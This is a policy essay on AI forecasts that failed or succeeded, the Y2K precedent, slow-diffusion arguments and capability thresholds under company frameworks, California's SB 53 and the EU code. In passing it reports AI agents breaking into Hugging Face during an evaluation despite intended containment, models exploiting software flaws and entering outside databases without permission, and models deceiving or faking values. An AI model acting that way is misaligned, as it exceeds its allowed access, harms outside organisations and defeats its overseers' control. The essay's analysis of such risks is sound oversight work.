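| Chess and Go | A program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence | Valid: search was enough to win | Came smaller |
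| Conversation | A machine that passed as human would have human-level intelligence | Valid: judges went largely by style | Cannot yet be judged for the strict test |
| Medical scans | The US would have too many radiologists by 2026 | Works: accuracy fell at new hospitals | Came smaller |
| Bar and medical exams | AI would displace lawyers and help patients decide what to do | Works: users got much less from the models than the scores implied | Came smaller with early models |
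| Coding | AI would cut developers' time by nearly 40% and soon write almost all code | Works: early gains were poor where no program could check the result | Came late |
| Election disinformation | AI fakes would disrupt the 2024 elections | Keeps pace: reaching voters stayed expensive | Came smaller |
| Virology | A model that matched top virologists would raise the risk of a deadly epidemic fivefold | Works: novices gained little in the laboratory | Cannot yet be judged |
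| Hacking | Attackers would exploit AI-discovered flaws on a mass scale | Keeps pace: attackers already had more flaws than they used | Came smaller so far |
| AI companies' thresholds | Companies would add safeguards, or halt | Adopted: a halt cost the companies too much | Safeguards followed, the halt came smaller |

In six of the nine cases, the main problem arose before adoption. Either the test measured less than people thought, or the ability did not hold up in real work. These cases are only weak evidence against the popular view that slow adoption holds AI back, because when an early step fails, we don't find out how later steps would have gone. If a tool makes too many mistakes at new hospitals, for example, we never learn how quickly hospitals would have adopted one that worked. Better models should fix these earlier problems first, so adoption and bottlenecks will probably matter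 more in future than they have so far.

### Telling the causes apart

There are several possible causes when nobody sees an effect. What to expect next depends on the cause, so it helps to know what evidence would tell the causes apart.

If a test measured less than it seemed to, wider use brings more failures and little benefit. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis. This was very useful for identifying sepsis in old records, but it couldn't help a doctor who had not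 yet spotted the infection. Slow adoption can't explain the failure, because hospitals were already using the tool.

If slow adoption is the cause, early adopters should see large gains while everyone else sees none. The companies that rewrote huge programs with AI agents in 2026 fit this pattern, but the developers in METR's first trial do not, since they had AI tools in early 2025 and took longer when they used them. Slow adoption is the most reassuring explanation for anyone whose forecast has just failed, because it implies that the predicted effect will eventually arrive. It should therefore be checked against the results of people who already use the technology.

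Work piles up in front of a bottleneck. This happened in software security in 2026, when the number of published flaws doubled and organisations still took about a month to install a patch. One could test whether a step is the bottleneck by adding people there without changing the AI. If output rises, that step was limiting it.

Growing demand can keep employment up despite a real gain in productivity, but then each worker should be producing more. Radiologists were reading about as many scans a day in 2024 as in 2018, so extra demand created by AI can't be the main reason hospitals kept hiring them. When opponents adapt, the harm should rise at first and then fall as they spend more on defence, but none of the nine cases clearly shows that sequence.

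Wrongdoers may also have already had plenty of what AI offers them. Propagandists had more false stories than they could spread, and hackers had more software flaws than they used, so more of either made little difference. If so, harm should jump when AI provides something wrongdoers lack, as it did with videos of child sexual abuse, which few abusers had the skill to fake before AI.

The remaining possibility is that people heeded the warning and prevented the harm. Good evidence for this would include a record of what they did and a similar group that did nothing and was harmed. The year 2000 computer problem offered an unusually good chance to make that comparison, but people still disagree about whether the preparations prevented the harm.

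### The year 2000 problem

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. People feared that banks, power grids and telephone networks would all fail at once. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on preparations, and nothing very serious happened there or anywhere else. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the spending had been necessary, but admitted some surprise that other countries had so little trouble.

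In *The Y2K scare*, the economist Quiggin (2004) argues that most of the money spent on preparing for Y2K was wasted. His best evidence comes from places that prepared late or hardly at all. In September 1999 the senators were particularly worried about China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Italy's official Y2K body had first met that February, and most of Eastern Europe had ignored the issue. None of these places suffered serious failures, and neither did the many small American businesses that had not prepared.

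Quiggin adds that events in 1999 had already suggested the fears were exaggerated. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of all failures to happen that year, because many programs look ahead to future dates. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero. That is a little too confident, because if critical failures were independent and three were expected in 1999, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none ($e^{-3} \approx 0.05$). With Gartner's 35% share, an expected three in 1999 would imply five or six afterwards, far fewer than a collapse would involve.

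Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, argues that people prevented the predicted failures. When engineers set clocks forward in tests, a Swedish nuclear reactor shut down, and the security system at a Chrysler car plant would not let anyone in or out. About a tenth of Visa's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. People fixed these faults in time.

Thomas also has an explanation for Italy. Early starters paid for the development of repair tools, which cut the cost of fixing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few cents. Suppliers had also corrected products that they sold everywhere, so countries that started late got much of the work cheaply or free. And Italy did act in the end. It spent about $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. (Telephone lines serve here as a rough substitute for the number of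 computer systems, which nobody had counted.)

That comparison makes Italy look better prepared than it was, because it covers only 1999 and American companies had started years earlier. With the full $100 billion, the American figure is about $580 per line, six times Italy's. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations set up to coordinate the work, argued that the real gaps between countries were much smaller than they looked, yet its own adjusted figures run from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. A fifty-fold fall in the cost of repairs, from $1.50 a line to three cents, could account for much of a gap that size, though probably not all of it.

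Both sides seem to be right about different failures. Fear of a general breakdown depended heavily on embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and power stations. In early 1999 experts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail, but by the end of the year more testing had lowered the estimate to 0.001%. Most of the feared failures would not have happened even without repairs, so this part was a false alarm. The faults in card machines and billing systems were real, and repairing them prevented trouble.

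It is harder to say whether the repairs were worth the cost, since Quiggin's alternative was to wait and fix whatever broke. That works well for a card machine, because everybody notices when it stops, but badly for a system that keeps running and gives wrong answers. In January 2000, a program in nine British hospitals began miscalculating patients' ages, so more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. The fault was discovered only when a health visitor noticed how many babies were being born with the condition.

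Quiggin's most useful point is that officials had an incentive to recommend expensive repairs. Those who did could not be proved wrong, because a quiet New Year would look like success and a bad one would show that the danger was real. If they had recommended waiting, they would have been blamed for any failure. Neither writer is neutral. Quiggin had published sceptical newspaper columns before the date, and Thomas had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem.

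None of the nine AI cases has received the verdict *was prevented*. The closest equivalent to Italy would be open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove. If these models are as capable as the protected ones but people still do little damage with them, the safeguards probably weren't what prevented the harm. This comparison could work within a few years for fraud or hacking, but it would take far too long for a rare catastrophe.

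### The argument from slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest argument that AI's effects will take decades. They argue that the invention of new AI methods, the development of products and diffusion each have their own speed limit. A sudden advance in the laboratory speeds up only invention. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean minor.

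Factory electrification is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, economists would have struggled to find electricity's effect in productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed it gained little at first. The large gains came after they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, which electric power made possible. They also had to train workers differently and give them more autonomy, and each industry had to work out these changes by trial and error.

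Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is at a similar stage. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study that reported these figures estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that people produced about a quarter more per hour when they worked with AI. The total gain was small because people used AI for so few of their working hours. If half of all working hours had the same benefit, productivity would rise by 12.5%.

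The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for focusing on the most cautious institutions, such as hospitals that spend months approving a sepsis tool, when individual doctors use chatbots without asking anyone.

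The figure for lawyers probably overstates regular use, since the American Bar Association found only 30% using AI in 2024. Even so, electrification is a poor guide to how quickly people will start using AI, because nobody has to rebuild a factory to use a chatbot, and it is available on computers and phones that people already own.

It may still be a good guide to how long the benefits take. Early electrified factories would have counted as adopters in a survey, but they had not yet reorganised their work. Most people who use AI at work still use it for part of a task, so a high rate of use alone does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor. Better evidence against them would be firms in many industries reorganising around AI within a few years and producing far more as a result. Software companies have begun to do this, but they have unusually good automatic checks on their work and face few legal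 barriers.

A slow start would not prove that AI is a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that proponents of that view go from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to claiming that AI is continuous with past technologies. The effects might be gradual only at first. Someone who expects a sharp acceleration later predicts much the same early years as someone who expects steady diffusion, so the record up to 2025 does little to show which of them is right.

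### Effects that need little diffusion

A stronger reply, from the AI Futures Project, is that the most important users of AI may be the companies that make it. An AI company can give a new model to its whole research staff the day it is ready, without waiting for a regulator or retraining an industry. If this speeds up research enough, it could produce systems that overcome many of the obstacles that slow other users.

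METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is the best evidence for this. Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for this sort of effect in *AGI is not a milestone*. They doubted that AI could speed up AI research without limit, but conceded that they could be wrong and that some effects might then be sudden. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said their framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through AI that improves itself.

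The disagreement is now mostly about which kinds of research AI can do. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They had asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to test their view by repeating the experiment with newer models. If reviewers start accepting the papers, the case for slow effects will be much weaker.

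AI agents that act alone can have consequences with even less diffusion. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no customer had adopted anything. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability (the tasks it can do) from its power to change the world, which depends on what people allow it to do. They argue that people can control AI by limiting its power, however capable it becomes. The distinction is useful, but OpenAI had meant to limit those agents' power and failed. Stronger isolation might have contained them. However, limiting a system's power is partly a choice and partly an engineering problem that gets harder as the system gets better at hacking.

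The diffusion argument is therefore persuasive about jobs and productivity, where millions of people have to change how they work. It is much less reassuring about a single company's research or a single group of agents.

### Milestones whose effects did follow

People remember forecasts that failed spectacularly, which makes the record look worse than it is. Suppose that 60 of 100 predictions come true and 40 fail, but people remember half of the failures and only one in twenty of the successes. They will remember 20 failures and 3 successes, and conclude that 87% of predictions fail. The nine cases here are all well known, so they are not a random sample and can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

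Machine translation is a counterexample. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became available as an app in 2010. Translators' employment did worse in areas where more people used the app. People might use it more where translators were already struggling, so the researchers also ran an instrumental-variable analysis, which relies on differences in use that should have no other connection to translators' jobs. The result held. In their VoxEU summary, *Lost in translation* (2025), they add that better machine translation also reduced demand for foreign-language skills in other occupations.

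According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, growth in the number of American translators and interpreters nearly stopped around 2010, their relative pay began to fall at about the same time, and more recently their numbers have dropped. So the effect started when machine translation was still plainly worse than a professional. Microsoft didn't announce that it had matched human translators on a set of Chinese news stories until 2018, about eight years later.

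Even this success depends on which forecast one uses. After a computer translated about 60 Russian sentences at a 1954 demonstration in New York, the organisers suggested that machine translation might be solved within three to five years. By that forecast, the effect came half a century late.

The homework-help company Chegg was hit much faster. Students paid a monthly fee for its worked answers to textbook questions. In May 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Chegg said the chatbot was hurting its growth in new customers, and its share price fell by almost half in a day. In October 2025 it cut 45% of its staff, blaming AI and a loss of visitors from Google. Blaming AI is very plausible here because a free product was doing what Chegg charged for, although a company in trouble may prefer that explanation to blaming its own decisions.

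In both examples, nearly all the conditions for the milestone to have its predicted consequences were met. A model that does well on exam questions can do what Chegg's customers wanted, so the test and the job were almost the same. Someone who needs the gist of a foreign email can put up with a few mistakes. Users didn't need a licence or an employer's approval, and no other step had to speed up first. Much the same is true of copywriters, whom Narayanan and Kapoor list with translators among the few occupations that had already lost many jobs by 2025.

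Starting from predictions also leaves out effects that nobody predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, points out that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", delusions that some people develop while talking to an overly agreeable chatbot. A list of failed predictions can therefore make AI look less consequential than it has been.

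Some milestones are too recent to have shown all their consequences. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics until a proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. The proof immediately established many theorems that mathematicians had already proved on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. It is too early to judge whether AI of this ability will transform mathematics as a profession or speed up other sciences.

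### Moved goalposts and forecasts that cannot fail

AI optimists often complain that critics move the goalposts. A critic says that a task requires real intelligence, a machine does it, and the critic decides that the task never required intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this happens and defend it by comparing it to mountaineering. Climbers sometimes reach what they took for the summit and find that the real peak is further on. Similarly, researchers discover what a benchmark leaves out only after a model has beaten it.

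This defence works if the critic also admits to having been wrong, as Hofstadter did when he said he used to think chess required thought. It works less well for someone who keeps revising the test but never the belief that AI is far from human ability. When AI passes several tests that turn out to be too easy, this shows that human ability is harder to match than it seemed, but also that AI has made a lot of progress. One way to tell an honest revision from an excuse is to ask the critic to name the next test in advance and say what passing it would show. Kapor and Kurzweil did this in 2002, and their rules have lasted more than twenty years.

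The opposite complaint is that many forecasts are too vague to be proved wrong. "Vulnpocalypse" has no date or size, and neither does a warning that AI is amplifying misinformation. Sceptics' forecasts can be hard to test too. A claim that AI's effects will take decades can't be proved wrong for many years, and if it makes an exception for self-improving AI, it might survive even a sudden transformation. Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that people will keep moving to tasks that AI can't yet do, so the standard for general intelligence will keep shifting. That could be true, but it makes it hard to say what would count as reaching general intelligence.

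They have also made some predictions that could be proved wrong sooner. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because such events depend so much on chance. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. A forecasting tournament can test the forecasting prediction, although how large a lead would be meaningful is somewhat open to argument.

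Vague forecasts also distort the verdicts. Simon, Turing, Hinton and Amodei gave dates, so their forecasts could be checked and were found to be too early. A forecast that AI would change everything is rated *cannot yet be judged*, which sounds better than being wrong, although the forecast is much less useful. Among the forecasts precise enough to check, people misjudged the milestones in both directions. Simon expected a computer chess champion thirty years too soon, while biosecurity experts expected AI to match a top team of virologists at least five years later than it did. But when people gave a date or a size for a consequence, they usually expected it to be earlier or larger than it was.

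## What the record implies for if-then commitments

So many premature or exaggerated forecasts could seem to discredit capability thresholds. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Past AI milestones mostly did not bring the effects that people predicted.
2. Capability thresholds are milestones.
3. Therefore, when a model crosses a capability threshold, people learn little about whether harm will follow.

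### How thresholds differ from other milestones

Most of the main predictions in the nine cases failed or came late. But those cases are famous, and AI did have the expected effects on translators and Chegg. Most of the failed predictions were also about jobs, elections or the nature of intelligence. The virology and hacking cases are the closest to the thresholds that companies use, and neither is settled yet.

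Whether a threshold is a milestone depends on how people choose and test it. Researchers pick milestones because everyone can see whether they have happened, whereas people who write thresholds are supposed to start from a harm and work backwards to the ability that would make it possible. For example, Karnofsky's weapons threshold requires that a model give a novice a substantial chance of success. A model that truly meets it has an ability that holds up in real work, so the definition already covers the links where most of the nine predictions failed.

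But nobody can safely test that definition directly, so evaluators use written questions and harmless laboratory tasks, which have the same weaknesses as other benchmarks. Companies also define some thresholds loosely. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports the criticism that observers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. The comparison with milestones therefore applies better to the tests than to the thresholds themselves.

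A quiet period after a threshold is crossed is also weaker evidence of a mistake than a quiet period after most milestones. Hinton's advice looked wrong once hospitals kept hiring radiologists. But most thresholds mark the point where harm becomes possible, so the people who set them can expect most crossings to pass without disaster.

Even if crossing a capability threshold is weak evidence that harm will follow, safeguards may still be worth having, depending on what they cost and how bad the harm would be.

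### When a small chance of harm is enough

Say that safeguards cost $C$ and would remove a share $r$ of a loss $L$, which has a chance $q$ of happening without them. They prevent an expected loss of $qrL$, so they are worth having when

$$q > \frac{C}{rL}$$

If $C = 1$, $r = 0.5$ and $L = 1{,}000$, the safeguards are worth having when the chance of harm exceeds 0.2%. These values could represent spending $100 million to halve the expected loss from a $100 billion catastrophe. If the chance were exactly 0.2%, the safeguards would break even, although on average 499 of every 500 crossings would bring no harm without them.

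By the same formula, a long halt in development is much harder to justify. If a halt cost $10 billion and also removed half the loss, the chance of the $100 billion catastrophe would have to exceed 20% for the halt to be worthwhile. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the chance would have to exceed 2%.

The share $r$ also depends on what other developers do. In a talk published as *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) said companies often ask whether a dangerous-capability test measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do. If criminals can get a similar model elsewhere, one company's safeguards might remove only 5% of the loss, which would raise the chance of harm needed to justify them from 0.2% to 2%. Rules that bind every developer raise $r$, which is a reason to adopt them.

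Nobody knows $q$. The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents gave chances of a deadly outbreak in 2028 that ranged from far below 0.2% to well above it, so reasonable people could disagree about whether a particular crossing carries a risk above 0.2%. People often dismiss safeguards because the harm is unlikely, but under the formula that is not enough reason to dismiss them.

### What five harmless crossings can show

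Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI treated a threshold as crossed at least five times, and no catastrophe followed. This does not necessarily mean that the thresholds are far too low.

As another illustration, assume that the five crossings were independent and that each had the same chance $q$ of causing a catastrophe. The probability that all five would pass without one is $(1-q)^5$, which stays above 5% until

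$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 45\%$$

At 95% confidence, five harmless crossings rule out only a chance of harm above about 45% per crossing. Ruling out a chance above 0.2% would take about 1,500 harmless crossings.

Of the five real crossings, two concerned biology, two hacking and one the speed of AI research, and the later models were much more capable. In most of these cases the companies had also added safeguards, which could account for a good outcome. If the safeguards did prevent harm, the warnings would look like false alarms, as they did with the year 2000 problem.

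Studies of what a model can help people do are better evidence than the absence of an attack. The laboratory trial with novices, though only a single trial, suggests that the two biology thresholds of 2025 were treated as crossed before the models were very dangerous. For hacking, smaller incidents suggest that the threshold was not treated as crossed too early. Five months after OpenAI first rated a model High, its agents broke into Hugging Face.

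### The cost of repeated alarms

A rule that is barely worth having at a 0.2% chance of harm will produce about 499 false alarms for every real one, and people may stop believing the alarms. Someone who remembers the warnings about GPT-2, then LLaMA, then the 2024 elections has some reason to discount the next warning about AI disinformation, even if the model is different.

Disbelief makes safeguards less effective, because staff take shortcuts and officials stop reading the reports. If $r$ in the first illustration falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the chance of harm needed to justify the safeguards rises from 0.2% to 1%. Someone who loses faith in warnings about biology may also ignore warnings about hacking. This loss of trust is the strongest practical objection to setting thresholds low, and the formula leaves it out if $C$ includes only the direct costs.

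*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty. A margin makes a missed danger less likely but adds false alarms, so it works best when an unnecessary response would do little harm. A company might block more questions about weapons on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before a halt.

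It also helps when companies state their uncertainty honestly. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and that statement remains true even if the model was harmless. Had Anthropic announced that Opus 4 could help novices build weapons, the later laboratory trial would have embarrassed the company. Companies could also publicly withdraw an alarm when new evidence counts against it, which would show that they base their alarms on evidence.

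### Six ways to decide when safeguards apply

A company or government can tie safeguards to something other than a capability. The table compares six designs by which links each one addresses in the chain from a score to an effect.

| Design | When safeguards apply | Links it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Evaluators judge that a model can do a dangerous task | Valid and works, if the tests are good | The tests are often poor substitutes for the task |
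| Risk threshold | The estimated chance and size of harm exceed a limit | All five, in principle | The estimates are unreliable |
| Measured uplift | People do much better with the model in a trial | Valid and works | Trials are slow and soon out of date |
| Incident trigger | Harm or a near miss occurs | All five, if harm has occurred | Too late if the first harm is very large |
| Threshold met on forecast | A developer expects a model to cross soon | None, but it gives time to prepare | Outsiders can hardly check it |
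| Duty without a trigger | Always | None needed | Must be cheap enough to apply to harmless models |

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) is the most careful comparison of capability and risk thresholds. Other industries already limit risk. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Many industries have a similar middle range, where operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

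Koessler and colleagues agree with part of the argument against capability thresholds. They say AI companies mostly ask whether a capability could cause great harm and neglect how likely the harm is. This can make thresholds too strict, because criminals may never get the model or society may strengthen its defences. A risk threshold takes these possibilities into account. It also lets a company treat different dangers consistently, so it doesn't spend heavily on a small biological risk while neglecting a larger hacking risk.

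Risk estimates are still highly unreliable, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set a limit on risk, use it to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. For example, a company might accept an added yearly risk of 0.1% that someone uses its model to release a dangerous weapon. If it thinks there is a 2% chance each year that someone with access will try, it should set the threshold at the level of capability that would give that person a 5% chance of success. If the chance of an attempt is 10%, the threshold should be at a 1% chance of success.

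The numbers in this example are invented, and real ones would be little better than guesses. Writing them down still lets critics see which guess they disagree with. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, recommends numerical estimates where modelling is possible and systematic qualitative modelling where it is not.

**Measured uplift.** A trial with real users directly addresses the two links that broke most often. If companies had relied only on the 2025 laboratory trial, they probably would not have applied their biology safeguards that summer. But the models it tested were out of date before the results appeared, and the trial was too small to rule out a fairly large benefit. Regular trials are probably more useful for checking the quicker tests than for deciding whether to release a particular model.

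Painter suggested that companies might need to base some commitments on incident reports or on how people use a model, because it was getting hard to design tasks that models would fail. An incident is excellent evidence because it shows that a model's ability works well enough outside tests to cause damage.

A commitment that takes effect only after harm occurs is best suited to harms made up of many small losses. If fraud would cause 1,000 equal losses, only 0.1% of the damage happens before a rule triggered by the first loss takes effect. If a single engineered epidemic would cause the same damage, the rule takes effect too late to prevent any of it. Investigators might also need years to establish that people had caused the epidemic and that AI had helped them. Using near misses as triggers would partly solve this problem, but only if somebody were required to report them.

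In spring 2025 Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for hacking. Google thought a revised model might reach the actual capability threshold within the next few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. Newman and colleagues welcomed the disclosure but objected that Google alone had decided where the threshold was and whether the model had crossed it.

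In November 2026, Anthropic declared its research threshold met partly because of models it expected to build. Acting early makes sense when safeguards take months to prepare. But it adds another forecast to the many that the commitment already relies on, so it will produce more false alarms. Pistillo proposes that companies watch for "precursory capabilities", which are components of a dangerous ability that appear before the full ability does. Standards bodies would define them for the entire industry, and outsiders could test for them, whereas outsiders can't check a company's private expectations.

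The Hugging Face break-in is the best argument for duties that apply whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. It happened during an evaluation, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. A duty to isolate agents securely during every dangerous test would have applied whatever the models' rating. Because such duties also fall on models that turn out to be harmless, they cannot be very burdensome, so they cannot replace thresholds for the strictest safeguards.

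These designs work well together. Always-on duties suit testing and reporting, incident triggers suit fraud and most hacking, and capability thresholds are hard to replace for harms that could be enormous the first time they occur.

### Thresholds for security

Painter's talk was about the thresholds at which a company must protect its model's weights. Companies borrowed many of their security levels from a report by the think tank RAND. One level is meant to stop hacking groups without government backing, and higher ones to stop states, though experts disagree about whether a company can keep out a determined state.

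Capability thresholds are a good way to decide when to tighten security, because a company can't retrieve model weights once someone has copied them. It can improve weak filters against misuse the day after it discovers the problem, but waiting for a theft before tightening security is a poor policy, even if the thief does no harm for years.

Painter argued that these commitments had also done some good before any model crossed a threshold. Company leaders tend to regard building better models as the core of the business and security as a sideline. Once they have promised not to go past a certain level without better security, inadequate security could one day delay their products, so they hire more people to work on it. This benefit depends on leaders believing they will have to keep the promise, but not on whether crossing the threshold leads to harm.

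If-then commitments can be a severe burden for a small company. Painter described the worry that a startup of about 30 people might have to stop all its research while everyone worked on security. He also thought it very likely that developers would feel pressure to break their own red lines because a competitor had done so. An early proposal included an escape clause for this. A developer could continue if it thought the world was already in great danger and that stopping would make matters worse, provided it told the authorities, called for government intervention and was open with its staff and the public. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its unilateral pause is close to what Painter feared, although Anthropic was fairly open about its reasons.

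### Promises that nobody made

Supporters of retroactive if-then commitments argue that existing thresholds come too late. They ask what a careful person would have promised in 2020, and give the example of a promise to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or to fake having the right values. Models have since done such things, or come close. On this view, companies should act as if they had made that promise, and pause until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place. Ambiguous evidence would be enough to require a pause, because the aim is to restrict systems that look potentially dangerous.

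The proposal is a useful check on companies loosening their standards as AI advances. If almost everyone in 2020 would have called a behaviour alarming, a company should have to explain why it is no longer alarmed. Some explanations will be good, though. A careful person in 2020 might have promised to pause once a machine could pass as human in conversation, which would have been a poor reason to pause.

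People who write the list today already know which behaviours have occurred, so they can choose the ones that support a pause. It would be fairer to use companies' written promises, such as OpenAI's 2025 promise about Critical models.

### Waiting for evidence of harm

Others draw the opposite lesson from failed predictions and think governments should wait for better evidence before regulating. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, they argue that the evidence is too limited to justify rules and that premature safeguards could hold back innovation. The nine cases partly support this view. Rules written in 2016 to manage a surplus of radiologists, or in 2019 to stop a flood of machine-written news, would have addressed problems that did not arrive as expected.

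During the debate over SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, the AI policy publication Transformer argued that if-then commitments are already a form of evidence-based policy. Companies have to make a plan and test their models, but the stricter rules apply only if the tests find a dangerous capability. If no model ever has one, development continues. Waiting for a catastrophe would provide better evidence, but the harm would be unacceptable.

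This reply is convincing as long as testing takes few resources and the tests are reasonably good. It is weaker when a company acts because it cannot rule a capability out, since the rules then apply without evidence that the model is dangerous. Even so, Transformer made a good point when it warned that legislation might take two years after a model crossed a threshold. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, less than eight months passed between models first taking over a small, weakly defended network and reliably taking over the hardest one.

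Those who want to wait also have more evidence to consider than they did in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that risks once considered hypothetical have become "serious, documented concerns", and cites models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. The argument for waiting until something happens no longer supports delay, at least for hacking. It would still support delay for biological weapons, where the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe.

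### What California requires

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. The California Assembly called it "much narrower" than the earlier bill, with "a very light-touch approach".

SB 53 places its strictest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and earned over $500 million in the previous year, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Brookings estimates that about five to eight companies qualify. The amount of computing is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the computing limit missed DeepSeek's models, which were much easier to hijack than similar American ones. From 2027, a state agency must report each year on whether the limits need to change.

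California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each large developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk by its consequences, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but lets the developer choose the capability thresholds. The developer must also describe how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally.

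Other duties have no capability trigger. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. It may redact published documents, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must keep the unredacted versions for five years. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

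Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger any disclosure rule under SB 53, and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would work as an incident trigger with a threshold low enough to catch near misses.

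California was able to act on the incident without a new threshold. On 16 November its attorney general sued OpenAI for damages and a court order under public nuisance and unfair competition laws (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. In the complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI withheld the full list of incidents (Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

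If the suit succeeds, developers will have a reason to prevent foreseeable harm at any level of capability. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and no company could pay the damages from a large enough catastrophe. The threat of damages is therefore weakest for catastrophes, the harms for which thresholds matter most.

New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks inspired by SB 53. A federal bill had not passed Congress by mid-November, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 53 would no longer apply if Congress overrode state AI laws.

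### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models. It identifies these mainly by whether their training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can meet the duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, or show that they comply in another way.

The code combines capability and risk thresholds. A developer must define risk tiers in advance, in terms of measurable capabilities, and should release a model only if all its systemic risks are acceptable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that the code also calls for an estimate of the actual risk, whereas companies had typically only compared test results with capability thresholds. This approach is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend. But CSET, a research centre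 at Georgetown University, points out that developers still decide how much risk is acceptable. They only have to decide beforehand, which makes it harder to relax the limit just before a release.

The code also makes some use of forecasts. A sample framework by METR (2025), based mainly on the code, includes a section for the developer's estimates of when its models will reach higher tiers. Where evidence is uncertain, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) often requires the developer to use state-of-the-art methods unless it can "conclusively" rule out the risk with simpler ones.

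Another part of the code applies to models in every tier. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must make particular people responsible for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The developer must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements would not stop a dangerous model by themselves, but they would make someone responsible for noticing one.

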